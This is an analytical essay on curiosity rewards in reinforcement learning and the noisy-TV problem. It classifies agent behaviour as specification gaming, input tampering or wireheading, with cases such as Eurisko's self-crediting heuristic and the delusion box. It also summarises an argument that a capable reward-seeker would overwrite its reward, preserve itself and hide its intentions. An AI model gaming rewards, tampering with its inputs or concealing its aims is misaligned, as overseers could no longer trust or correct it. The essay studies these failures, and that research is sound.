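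In *Super Mario Bros.*, the curiosity reward closely matches the aim of the game. The agent cannot predict the details of an unfamiliar area, so it earns reward by reaching new areas, and the player's task is to advance through the levels. OpenAI reports that its agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues got this result by running 2,048 copies of the game in parallel, and the agent explored much more than it did with 128. Specification gaming tends to get worse as an agent gets better at maximising its reward, but this agent's play improved.

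The result was different in *Pong*, where two players hit a ball back and forth and each scores when the other misses. OpenAI found that the curious agent, playing against the game's built-in opponent, tried to prolong the game instead of winning it. During training, the games grew longer while the agent's score levelled off, from which Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces.

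Nobody had asked the agent to win, although this looks like specification gaming if the designer wanted it to. Burda and colleagues point out that the score is only a proxy for how well an agent explores. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, the score became meaningless, so they measured rally length instead and took longer rallies as a sign that the agent was learning to play. The same behaviour counts as a failure in one version of the game and a success in the other because the researchers were looking for different things.

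In *Bowling*, if the flashing scoreboard attracted the agent, as OpenAI thinks, the agent bowled well only because the scoreboard flashes after good play. Had it flashed after a gutter ball, the same agent would presumably have learned to miss the pins. The comparison with agents trained on the score also calls for caution, because they learned from a "clipped" score. Clipping usually limits the size of each reward, so a strike may have counted for no more than a single pin.

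A designer therefore can't tell from the formula for prediction error whether it will produce good behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly to include the training environment as well as the reward, so researchers changed the specification when they put a television in the maze, even though the reward function stayed the same. Prediction error was a decent stand-in for learning in the deterministic maze, but it stopped being one when they added the television.

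### Can an agent game a purpose it doesn't know?

Someone might object that gaming a rule implies knowing what the rule is for. A student who copies homework knows that the teacher wanted them to learn the material. A curious agent has a policy, a forward model and a stream of rewards, none of which represents the designer's wish that the agent ignore the television.

This is true, but neither definition requires such knowledge. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents simple test environments for several safety problems, including one it calls reward gaming. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as the designer intended. This lets researchers diagnose reward gaming in an agent that has no access to the intended objective. The boat agent presumably didn't know it was in a race, and nobody denies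 that it was specification gaming for that reason. The objection does count against the word "gaming", which suggests cheating, but it doesn't show that noise capture belongs in a different category from the boat's behavior in the lagoon.

A related objection is that the agent did nothing wrong, since it maximised exactly the reward it received. Krakovna and colleagues agree, attributing specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that developers of such algorithms can even see it as a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the stated objective.

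This distinction between faults in the specification and faults in the algorithm is harder to apply to curiosity, because part of the reward is a learning algorithm. With a larger forward model, the agent that kept tagging walls might have stopped. Its fault seems to have been in both the algorithm and the specification, since the reward is specified as the forward model's errors.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, and that correct specification therefore matters more as algorithms improve. For a curious agent, the effect depends on which part improves. A better policy learner will probably find the television sooner, while a better forward model removes traps like the tagged walls but not the television.

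### A wrong measure or too much weight

The most serious objection is that curiosity is meant as an exploration bonus, not the final objective, so judging it as a specification of the task may seem unfair. But Krakovna and colleagues count auxiliary rewards as part of the task specification. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and nothing in that sum separates the goal from the aid. If watching the television yields the largest sum, then the designer has specified watching television, regardless of intent.

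I find this convincing as far as the definition goes, but the objection still points to a real distinction. *Goal Hijacking* separates two failures that are easy to confuse. In what it calls reward hacking, the agent exploits a proxy that measures the wrong thing. In goal hijacking, the bonus may work as intended but outweigh the task. The post's example is an agent with a novelty bonus in a vast open world. The bonus correctly rewards the agent for visiting new places, but the agent can keep visiting them forever and never finish the main quest.

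An agent in front of a television has the first problem because its bonus, which is supposed to indicate that there is something to learn, stays high when there is nothing left to learn. A designer could tell this agent from an open-world explorer by testing each agent's forward model on fresh observations from across the environment. Only the explorer's model should keep improving.

The remedies differ too. If the bonus is accurate but outweighs the task reward, the designer can lower β or raise the reward for the goal. If the bonus measures the wrong thing, these changes may not be enough, because lowering β doesn't get an agent out of the trap if it hasn't yet found the goal. The designer then needs a better measure.

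You can't tell from scores alone which problem an agent has. When Burda and colleagues added curiosity to the extrinsic reward in five Atari games, the average score rose from 1,783 to about 2,505 in *Montezuma's Revenge* but fell from about 5,020 to about 3,037 in *Private Eye*. They ran each method three times per game, and the *Private Eye* results varied a lot, so the fall may be partly luck. If the fall is real, the bonus could have led the agent to something unpredictable and useless, or rewarded genuine exploration that didn't score points. The researchers hadn't noticed capture by noise in their games, which is weak evidence for the second explanation.

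In a maze with a television, the two problems reinforce each other. An accurate bonus can distract the agent only until it has learned all it can about the maze, but noise produces a bonus that never runs out.

Whether capture counts as specification gaming depends on the intended outcome. If the designer wanted the agent to learn about its surroundings, an agent that settles in front of the television is a clear case, whatever the value of β. If the designer cared only about the goal, capture counts only when the television keeps the agent from reaching it. By that standard, the agents that eventually learned to reach the goal despite the television did what the designer wanted, and the noise at most slowed them down.

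Captured agents also don't always show the pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe as typical, in which the proxy and the true reward first rise together, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. In the worked example with β = 0.0075, the agent has reason to switch to the television only once the value of the trip to the goal has fallen from as much as 0.74 to below the television's 0.675, so its combined return may already be falling when it switches. A designer who waited for the proxy to climb while task performance dropped could miss the capture.

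### Older cases

The noisy-TV problem is old by the standards of this literature, but it isn't the oldest example. The general observation that optimising a measure leads to perverse results is called Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford, is a good candidate for an earlier case among computer programs.

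Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own search. It gave each heuristic a "Worth" of up to 1,000. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He was excited but could not at first see what made it so good. H59 had been adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture.

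The trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add to it. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. H59 fits the definition of specification gaming because it had high measured worth and no real merit. But it got its high score by falsifying the records behind the score, so it is closer to reward tampering than a curious agent watching television is.

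The story rests on a single paragraph by Lenat, the program's author, which gives no record of the run. Lenat was also closely involved when Eurisko designed fleets for a war game. He went through its results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the resulting tournament win. It is therefore hard to know how much Eurisko would have found alone. Still, he had little reason to invent an embarrassing bug, and he published the account within a few years.

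The fleets also show how much depends on the intended outcome. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Some of its designs exploited quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so for him this was a success. The organisers were chagrined and changed the rules for the following year. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate a clever solution from an exploited loophole, and Lenat and the organisers could reasonably disagree about which this was.

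Eurisko's false claims of discovery were published in 1983, eight years before Schmidhuber's curiosity papers. Burda and colleagues list one of those papers among methods that reward prediction error and another among methods that reward improvement in the forward model. This suggests that Schmidhuber already saw a weakness in rewarding error alone, since a model stops improving on pure noise and so stops earning a reward for improvement. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an evolved circuit that was supposed to produce its own oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The boat race followed in 2016, and by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, partly from existing lists.

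The noisy TV was therefore an early idea that was tested fairly late. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze in 2018 and described this as a test of "a common thought experiment". The example of the boat circling in its lagoon was already two years old.

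## Whether capture by noise is wireheading

Wireheading is a more serious charge than specification gaming because a wireheading agent acts directly on its reward machinery, which specification gaming leaves as the designer built it. Whether the agent in front of the television is wireheading depends on how its actions lead to its reward. In the rat experiments that gave wireheading its name, the current ran through a wire straight into the brain.

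### The rat and the pedal

The psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and gave it short bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that current in certain parts of the brain works as a reward.

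Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a box in which rats could step on a pedal to send current into their own brains, and got nothing else for it. With the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, rats stepped on it 200 or more times in the first hour, and rates reached 7,000 an hour when the electrode was in the most effective region. To get more current, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would accept for food.

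Whether the rats ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down a lot when they had access to the pedal all day.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) cites these rats as a real case of tampering with a reward function. The current bypassed every step by which food or safety normally leads to reward. But the experimenters installed the wire, and the rat only learned to press a pedal, much as a curious agent learns to press a button that changes the channel. The two behaviors look alike from outside, so any argument that they differ has to depend on what happens between the press and the reward.

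### Where an agent can interfere

Reward normally reaches an agent in stages. Something happens in the world, a sensor reports it, a reward function turns the report into a number, and the learning algorithm receives the number. An agent can get reward it shouldn't have in several ways:

- It can game the reward function by finding a situation that the function overpays. The boat circling in its lagoon did this, and every stage worked as built.
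- It can tamper with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, which lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.
- It can change the function. In another of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.
- It can set the signal, for instance by writing a large number into the memory location that holds the reward. The current in the rat's brain is the nearest biological equivalent.

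Eurisko's heuristic H59 belongs with the inputs, since it falsified the list of discoverers and left the rest of the scoring alone.

Researchers disagree about how many of these to call wireheading. Everitt and colleagues apply the word to tampering with the reward function's code or its output. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it for subverting either evidence or reward, and leaves agents that modify themselves to a companion paper. In its notation,

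r = d(ř)

where ř is the reward the agent ought to get, r is the reward it observes, and d is a "self-delusion function". An honest sensor has d(ř) = ř. If the agent rewires the sensor to report 1 all the time, then d(ř) = 1 whatever ř is. On this usage the car with the GPS bug is wireheading. On the narrower usage of Everitt and colleagues it isn't, but an agent that rewrites the function's code or sets the signal is.

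### Tracing the path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues make these distinctions precise with causal influence diagrams. Each variable is a node, and an arrow means that one variable may influence another. The agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. This requires a chain of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through the event, to a reward. Without such a chain, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause the event, however capable it is, but the presence of a chain doesn't establish that the agent has one.

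Their running example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. But the program starts out rewarding rocks instead, and it is corrected only if the agent passes a tile that represents the user. Each θ also has its own tile, which flips its value between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both values to 1 and collect both diamonds and rocks.

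In this grid, the agent's actions normally affect reward by changing the state, which is the position of the rocks and diamonds. Flipping θ affects reward by changing the reward function instead. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the function as breaking conditions that the designer relies on. Here the conditions are that the agent doesn't step on the θ tiles and doesn't walk around the user. Breaking either one counts, so the agent tampers when it avoids a correction as well as when it makes a change.

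In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, as if it had taped pictures over part of its camera lens. Its action alters the camera, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. The reward function is intact, but it counts diamonds that aren't there.

Mere gaming isn't reward tampering because the agent changes neither the sensor nor the reward function. If the function gives too much reward to some state, the agent simply goes to that state. The boundary is somewhat unclear, though, since Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming that fools the function with false input. They also concede that nobody can identify tampering with a reward function before deciding which part of the environment counts as the function. In the grid, for example, the θ tiles count as the function only if someone gives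 them that role.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

How could a designer stop an agent from changing its reward function, if the agent is able to? Everitt and colleagues credit a solution to Schmidhuber, who was designing programs in 2007 that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent should judge each possible future by the function it has now, and ignore the function it would have by then. At time k, it replaces

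Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ) with Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state at a future time t, θₜ the reward function in force at that time, and θₖ the present one. An agent that now values diamonds gains nothing by rewriting its function to value rocks, because its present function gives a future full of rocks a low score.

However, the agent's later choices will follow whatever reward function it has at that time. An agent that takes this into account wants to keep its present function, so that its later choices serve its present aims. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user. It doesn't flip the tiles either, and it ends up gathering diamonds as the designer wanted.

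This protects the function but not its inputs. A current function that counts pictures of diamonds will give a high score to a future with pictures taped to the lens. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing reward from what the agent believes about the world rather than what it observes. An agent that taped the pictures there itself would presumably know they weren't diamonds. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, where viewers know the film is make-believe and don't revise their beliefs about the real world. He demonstrates the idea on two simple examples and doesn't claim a general proof.

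### The forward model inside the reward

All of this assumes a reward function that ought to stay put unless the designer corrects it. Prediction-error curiosity isn't like that. If w stands for the forward model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the reward is

R = ‖f_w(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The forward model is part of the reward function, and it trains on whatever the agent observes. The agent's actions can therefore affect later reward by changing its observations, which change the model's parameters, w. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a route through the reward function was a warning sign. For a curious agent, the reward is meant to work this way, since curiosity about a room fades only because the agent's visits change w.

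Finding such a route therefore doesn't show whether a curious agent is tampering. Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic objectives to future work, but their method suggests a test: whether the behaviour would still earn reward if we cut the arrow from the agent's observations to the forward model, so that w stays fixed. If it would, the agent wasn't exploiting its influence over the reward function; otherwise, it was.

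Judging plans by the present reward function would build the same cut into the agent's planning. Suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead, without discounting. At each step it can watch the ten-picture television, for a reward of 0.9, or visit an unfamiliar room, where the reward is the forward model's error, which starts at 1 and halves with each visit. Ten visits to the room would yield about 2 in total, but a planner that holds w fixed expects 10 from them and only 9 from the television, so it goes to the room. After that visit the error is 1/2, and the planner expects 5 from the room and 9 from the television, so it goes to the television and stays. Planning with the present reward function therefore delays capture by one visit per unfamiliar room but doesn't prevent it.

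The version of the agent that anticipates its own change of mind also has a reason to stop its forward model from learning. By its present function, ten steps in the room are worth 10. If the forward model learns, however, the agent will leave for the television after one step, and by the same function that future is worth only 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. Everitt and colleagues similarly find that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, because a different model could represent the same beliefs differently and so change what the agent pursues. In an ordinary curiosity experiment no action blocks the training, so the agent cannot act on this incentive. But a remedy for one kind of tampering could give a curious agent a reason to attempt another.

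### Five cases

The cases below are ordered from least to most like wireheading. The order is based on definitions from Everitt and colleagues, who don't discuss curiosity rewards themselves.

| What the agent does | What it changes | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a television that is already on | Its own position | Gaming |
| Presses the remote | An object in the world | Gaming |
| Makes its own noise | The world, or its own sensor | Gaming, or input tampering if in the sensor |
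| Keeps its forward model ignorant | The reward function, through its training data | Function tampering, if the designer relied on the model to learn |
| Overwrites the reward value | The signal | Wireheading |

An agent that watches a television that was already on has only chosen where to stand. The camera records the screen correctly, the forward model trains on each picture as usual, and the reward is the squared error the designer specified. If we fixed the forward model's weights, the agent would still receive a reward of 0.9 per step from watching the television, so it isn't exploiting its influence over the weights. Everitt and colleagues allow the relation between the world and the observation to vary within limits, as when an agent turns its head, and looking at a screen is surely within those limits.

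An agent that changes channels with a television remote is harder to classify, because it causes the surprises that reward it. That alone doesn't make it tampering, since agents are supposed to change the world to earn reward, for example by pushing a diamond into the goal area. A better argument for calling it tampering is that a television resembles a picture held in front of a camera. Everitt and colleagues count such a picture as input tampering, even though the camera records it accurately. But they focus on the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task. A picture over the lens hides those features, whereas a new channel on a screen across the room leaves the rest of the room in view. Pressing the remote is therefore gaming rather than tampering, though less clearly so as the screen gets larger.

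"Making one's own noise" covers both gaming and input tampering. The agent that fired at walls was gaming its reward, because the marks it couldn't predict were really on the walls. The car in the valley had a control that froze it and returned random numbers in place of its true position and speed. Using that control cuts the link between the car's state and the observation, which is input tampering by the definition above. The researchers added the control on purpose, so the agent used an option it was given more than it broke into anything, but Olds also gave his rats the pedal. The idle action that replaced the agent's whole view with a random photograph is input tampering too.

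Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less incentive to corrupt its observations when it shares them with the reward function, because it needs the information to act. This gives a curious agent little protection. Once random numbers give more reward than anything else within reach, the agent only needs to keep using the control, which it can do without accurate observations.

An agent can collect reward by keeping its forward model inaccurate only if that reward is learned. Suppose the model is so small that learning room A makes it forget room B, and the reverse. An agent that alternates between the rooms gets a prediction error of 1 on every visit, more than the television gives, even though nothing in the environment is random. If the weights were frozen when the model could predict A but not B, the agent would get no reward in A and would do better to stay in B. Alternating is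 rewarded only because each visit undoes what the model learned on the last one, so here the agent does exploit its influence over the reward function.

In the grid with the user, avoiding the user counts as tampering because the designer relied on the user's correction reaching the reward function. By the same reasoning, an agent tampers if it arranges its experience so that the forward model never settles, when the designer was relying on the model to settle. If the designer knew that the model forgets and simply let the agent go wherever the error was large, the case would be closer to gaming. To count as tampering, the agent's ignorance must also be how it gets the reward. The agent captured in the half-noisy grid stayed ignorant of the learnable half, but it earned nothing from that ignorance because it was hardly ever there.

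Overwriting the reward value is wireheading by any definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it is also the best available strategy for an agent that tries to maximise reward. A simple agent associates reward with doing what people ask, like a bear that does a trick to get a fish. An agent that understood the world well enough would see that the reward is stored in memory and that overwriting it yields more reward than doing what people ask. If it expected to be able to do this later, it would have reasons to preserve itself and hide its intentions. The argument applies only to an agent that aims at the number itself and can reach the memory where it is stored. An agent in a simulated maze has no action that changes that memory, so the argument does not apply to it.

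Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by performing certain actions in the right order. An agent rewarded by the game's score might be able to use the bug to set the score directly. The bug would probably be less useful to an agent rewarded by curiosity, because the program that computes prediction errors runs outside the game. Such an agent could use the bug to fill the screen with random pixels, but its reward would still accurately measure its prediction error.

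### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which agents would falsify their own observations if they could. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step the agent takes an ordinary action and also sends the box a short program. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged.

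The idealised agents consider every computable environment that fits their experience, give each a probability, and choose the action with the best expected outcome. No real computer could do all this. The agents differ in what they value and in how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It programs the box to make that number 1. Ring and Orseau calculate when it would do so. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ its expected reward without using the box, it uses the box no later than when

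P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be about 67% sure when r̄ = 0.5 and about 91% sure when r̄ = 0.9, because it has less to gain at the higher value. It can leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world.

The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal, but it can tell that it has done so only from its observations. Each extra step halves the goal's value. If the shortest convincing sequence of observations has length n and the real route takes m steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For a three-step illusion and a ten-step route, the threshold is 1/128, so a suspicion of less than 1% can be enough.

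The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly and 0 otherwise, so it programs the box to show something predictable. Unlike the reward-seeker, this agent and the goal-seeker have to replace their observations with ones they create, so they no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes these two agents more like human drug users than the reward-seeker is.

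The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total probability it originally gave to all the environments that fit its history h, so its utility rises as it rules environments out. The box doesn't help it, because only real observations can rule out hypotheses about the world on the other side. When Muehlhauser (2013) asked for the intuition in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau answered that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent can't surprise itself with something it wrote, because it already knows what it wrote.

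Hibbard remarks that the arguments about the first three agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". This is fair, and Ring and Orseau themselves label them "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. The formal gaps seem less serious for the reward-seeker than for the knowledge-seeker, because a constant reward of 1 plainly beats anything less. For the knowledge-seeker, Ring and Orseau argue only that an optimal agent, which already knows the true environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

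*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a knowledge-seeker may prefer the real world to a delusion box if the box's programs can't generate every observation at random with equal probability. A box that could do this would be a noisy TV, and that reason to prefer the real world would no longer apply. The agent would know the program but not the next observation, and each observation would make its history less probable.

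### Knowledge-seekers and noise

The weakness is in treating an improbable history as a sign of knowledge. This works in a deterministic world, where each hypothesis predicts one definite observation, so a history can become improbable only as hypotheses that predicted something else are ruled out. But a history can become improbable in a random world without ruling out anything. After n pictures on the ten-picture television, an agent that already knew all there is to know about the television has seen a sequence with probability 10⁻ⁿ without learning anything.

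Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that the original knowledge-seeking agent eventually behaves optimally, but only for deterministic environments. He told Muehlhauser that in other environments the agent might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced the original agent with one that doesn't count noise as information.

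Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set the definitions side by side. Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses, gives hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), and that ν gives an observation e the probability ν(e). The agent's overall probability for e is the average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

An observation can be uncertain because the weights are spread over several hypotheses or because the hypotheses themselves are random. The "Square" agent has utility −ξ and the "Shannon" agent has utility −log ξ, both computed over the whole history. Neither can tell the two sources apart. The "KL" agent of Orseau and colleagues is rewarded only for change in the weights:

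utility = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

where Ent is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how undecided the agent is between its hypotheses.

A coin example illustrates the difference. An agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so it expects heads with probability 0.75. For simplicity, this example counts the surprisal of each flip separately.

| | Surprisal of the flip | Fall in entropy of the weights |
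|---|---|---|
| Heads (probability 0.75) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Tails (probability 0.25) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Expected | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Any later flip, once tails has come up | 0.69 | 0 |

Both measures initially give the agent a reason to flip the coin. After a tail, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has nothing left to learn about it. Surprisal now gives more reward per flip than was expected at the start, and continues to do so on every later flip, while the fall in entropy gives none. When the falls in entropy are added up over any number of flips, the intermediate entropies cancel, so the total reward is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end. This total can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is the agent's initial uncertainty about the coin.

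*AIXIjs* (2017) includes a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", in which the agent starts in a grid next to a tile that emits random observations. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and kept watching the tile, while the KL agent explored the grid as usual. The toy world was built to trap the Square and Shannon agents, so the result confirms the theory more than it adds to it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also concludes that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from telling environments apart, but notes that entropy-seeking and KL agents both do well in every deterministic computable environment.

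Prediction-error curiosity is closer to the Shannon agent, since its usual form amounts to surprisal. So the result that knowledge-seekers resist self-delusion doesn't apply to the curious agents in mazes and Atari games. That result holds for an ideal agent that can compare all its hypotheses exactly. Whether a real program can approximate information gain well enough to ignore a television is a separate question.

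The KL agent's formula also does not protect a program that values the formula's output more than the knowledge. Such a program would be a reward-seeker with an unusual reward, and if it could write to the memory that stored the output, Ring and Orseau's argument about the first agent would apply to it.

### The dark room

Rewarding an agent for being right instead of wrong would stop it from seeking out static, but would trap it instead in a place where nothing changes. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker would get a reward of 1 at every step in a dark room, because it could always correctly predict more darkness. In front of the ten-picture television, its best guess is right one time in ten. With γ = 0.99, its expected discounted reward is 100 in the dark room and 10 in front of the television.

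To this agent, a familiar lit corridor that never changes is worth as much as a dark room. The agent avoids anything unfamiliar because it would make prediction errors in a new room. It learns only enough to find somewhere predictable and stay there. Ring and Orseau describe its position as a cruel dilemma if it must also survive, because learning about dangers involves making prediction errors.

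Orseau describes a version of this trap in his conversation with Muehlhauser. If someone misread knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures, an agent could satisfy it by jumping into a place where every observation is the same whatever it does, because its predictions would be perfect from then on. He adds that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a move, and Orseau and colleagues show that their 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Once the agent knows what darkness and static are, both are worthless to it because neither can change the weights on its hypotheses.

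The distinction between gaming and tampering applies here too. An agent that walks into a dark room and stays there is gaming a reward for correct predictions, just as the agent at the television is gaming a reward for incorrect ones. An agent that covers its own camera, or programs the delusion box to show black, is tampering with its inputs.

### How far the word stretches

An agent staring at a detuned television gets what it values and learns nothing about the world. Orseau said one could well consider this "self-delusion", but a deluded agent has false observations or beliefs, and this agent needn't have either. It sees what is on the screen, and its forward model may give every picture the right probability.

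So watching the television and pressing the remote don't count as wireheading, even in the broad sense. An agent that feeds noise into its own sensor is wireheading in the broad sense, and so is one that deliberately stays ignorant when the designer was relying on its forward model to learn. Only overwriting the reward value, the last of the five cases, is wireheading in the narrow sense, and none of the captured agents in mazes and games did that.

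Whether a designer calls capture by noise wireheading affects which defence they try. The obvious defence against an agent overwriting its reward is to isolate the reward process so that no action can reach it, though Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to hold against ever more capable agents. Isolation would not stop the curious agent in the maze from watching the television, because that agent had no access to its reward process. A reward for information gain would make the television worthless to the agent, but it would not stop an agent that could overwrite the computed reward, since the reward would then no longer depend on the formula.

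## How repaired curiosity rewards resist noise, and how each can still be exploited

A real program can't calculate information gain as exactly as the ideal knowledge-seeking agent does, so it has to use something easier to compute, which is another proxy for learning. Each of the repairs below removes the reward for some kind of noise, but the agent can still collect reward without learning anything useful. Experiments have shown some of these exploits, while others are supported only by argument.

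### Improvement instead of error

The first repair came soon after the problem, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991). Schmidhuber's earlier design rewarded a program whenever its forward model was wrong, and he expected the program to get "bored" with whatever the model had learned. He points out that in a partly random world, such a program will concentrate on what is "inherently unpredictable". He also saw that even among things the program can learn, nothing in that reward leads it to start with the easy ones.

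His answer to both was to reward changes in the forward model's reliability. A second network, the confidence module C, learns to predict how large the forward model's error will be in each situation. After each observation the program adjusts both networks, and the reward is the fall in the error that C expects:

rⁱ = C(x, a) before − C(x, a) after

The agent gains 0.3 if the expected error for a corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and loses 0.3 if it rises back to 0.8. In front of the ten-picture television, the expected error settles at around 0.9. Its small ups and downs cancel out, so the reward averages zero even though the error stays high.

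Schmidhuber tested the idea in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose responses were partly random. He measured the forward model's error only on the predictable responses. With the curiosity reward, this error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. That figure is a maximum, so the typical gain may have been smaller, and the short paper leaves the details to a technical report. But the curious program found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them.

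### Progress measured on a single picture

A simpler version of the reward does without the confidence module. It compares the forward model's error on one observation before and after training on that same observation:

rⁱ = error on x′ before training − error on x′ after training

This version rewards the agent for watching noise. Suppose the forward model already makes the best possible prediction for the ten-picture television, so its squared error on the next picture is 0.9, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the picture it has just seen. The error on that picture drops to 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, and the agent earns about 0.17. But the next picture is a fresh draw, and the updated model's expected error on it is 0.909, slightly higher than before. The agent has earned a reward for making its model worse, and it can keep earning rewards this way for as long as it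 watches.

Bhaskara and Wang's half-noisy grid shows the effect. The agent rewarded for one-step improvement ended with an average error of 2.94 on the learnable cells, far better than the 7.11 of the agent rewarded for raw error but no better than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random. It spent only 32% of its late training in the learnable half, against 43% for the random agent. The results of the five runs overlap, so I wouldn't conclude that rewarding one-step improvement is worse than moving at random, only that it gave no advantage here. Random movement was also unusually effective in this grid, because the learnable half began right beside the starting cell and there were no walls.

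Bhaskara and Wang treat this reward as a one-step version of Schmidhuber's idea. His confidence module pools many observations, while the one-step version uses only one, so the failure is stronger evidence against the one-step version than against rewarding progress.

Hou and colleagues put the averaging back in a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. Their agent updates its forward model in rounds. It also keeps a queue of recent situations and the errors it made in them, and a second network g learns from this queue what error to expect from the previous round's model. The reward is

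rⁱ = g(x, a) − log(mean squared error of the present model)

where g predicts the logarithm of the error too. Once the forward model has learned all it can about the television, its present error is on average what g expects, so the reward averages zero.

They also prove a link between the reward and information gain, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise. The reward is zero when information gain is zero, and otherwise it is at least as large as the information gain divided by a constant. This guarantees that the agent is rewarded when it learns, but it sets no upper bound, so the agent could still get a large reward for learning very little. A designer worried about exploitation needs an upper bound.

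### Information gain and disagreement

A program can also try to compute information gain directly. If p(w) describes what it believes about the forward model's weights, the reward for new data is

rⁱ = KL(p(w | data) ‖ p(w))

which measures how far the data moved the belief. Like the KL agent's reward, it stops paying for random pictures once the program knows the odds. The difficulty is the cost. Hou and colleagues note that the program has to maintain a whole distribution over possible models, and that the usual ways of doing this are hard to scale up to images.

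This formula also rewards forgetting, because the divergence is positive for any change of belief. Suppose the program's belief about what lies behind a door moves from 50:50 to 99:1 and later returns to 50:50. If the program computes the reward from its current belief each time, the reward is 0.64 for learning and 1.61 for forgetting. An ideal reasoner would never expose this flaw because it doesn't forget, but neural networks do forget. This exploit is inferred from the formula alone.

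Ensemble disagreement is a simpler substitute. The designer trains several forward models f₁, f₂ and so on, and rewards the variance of their predictions:

rⁱ = Varᵢ[fᵢ(x, a)]

Models with no data from a room make different predictions about it, and their predictions converge as they train. In front of the television, they should all end up predicting 0.1 in every position. Each prediction still has an error of 0.9, but the agent gets no reward because the predictions match.

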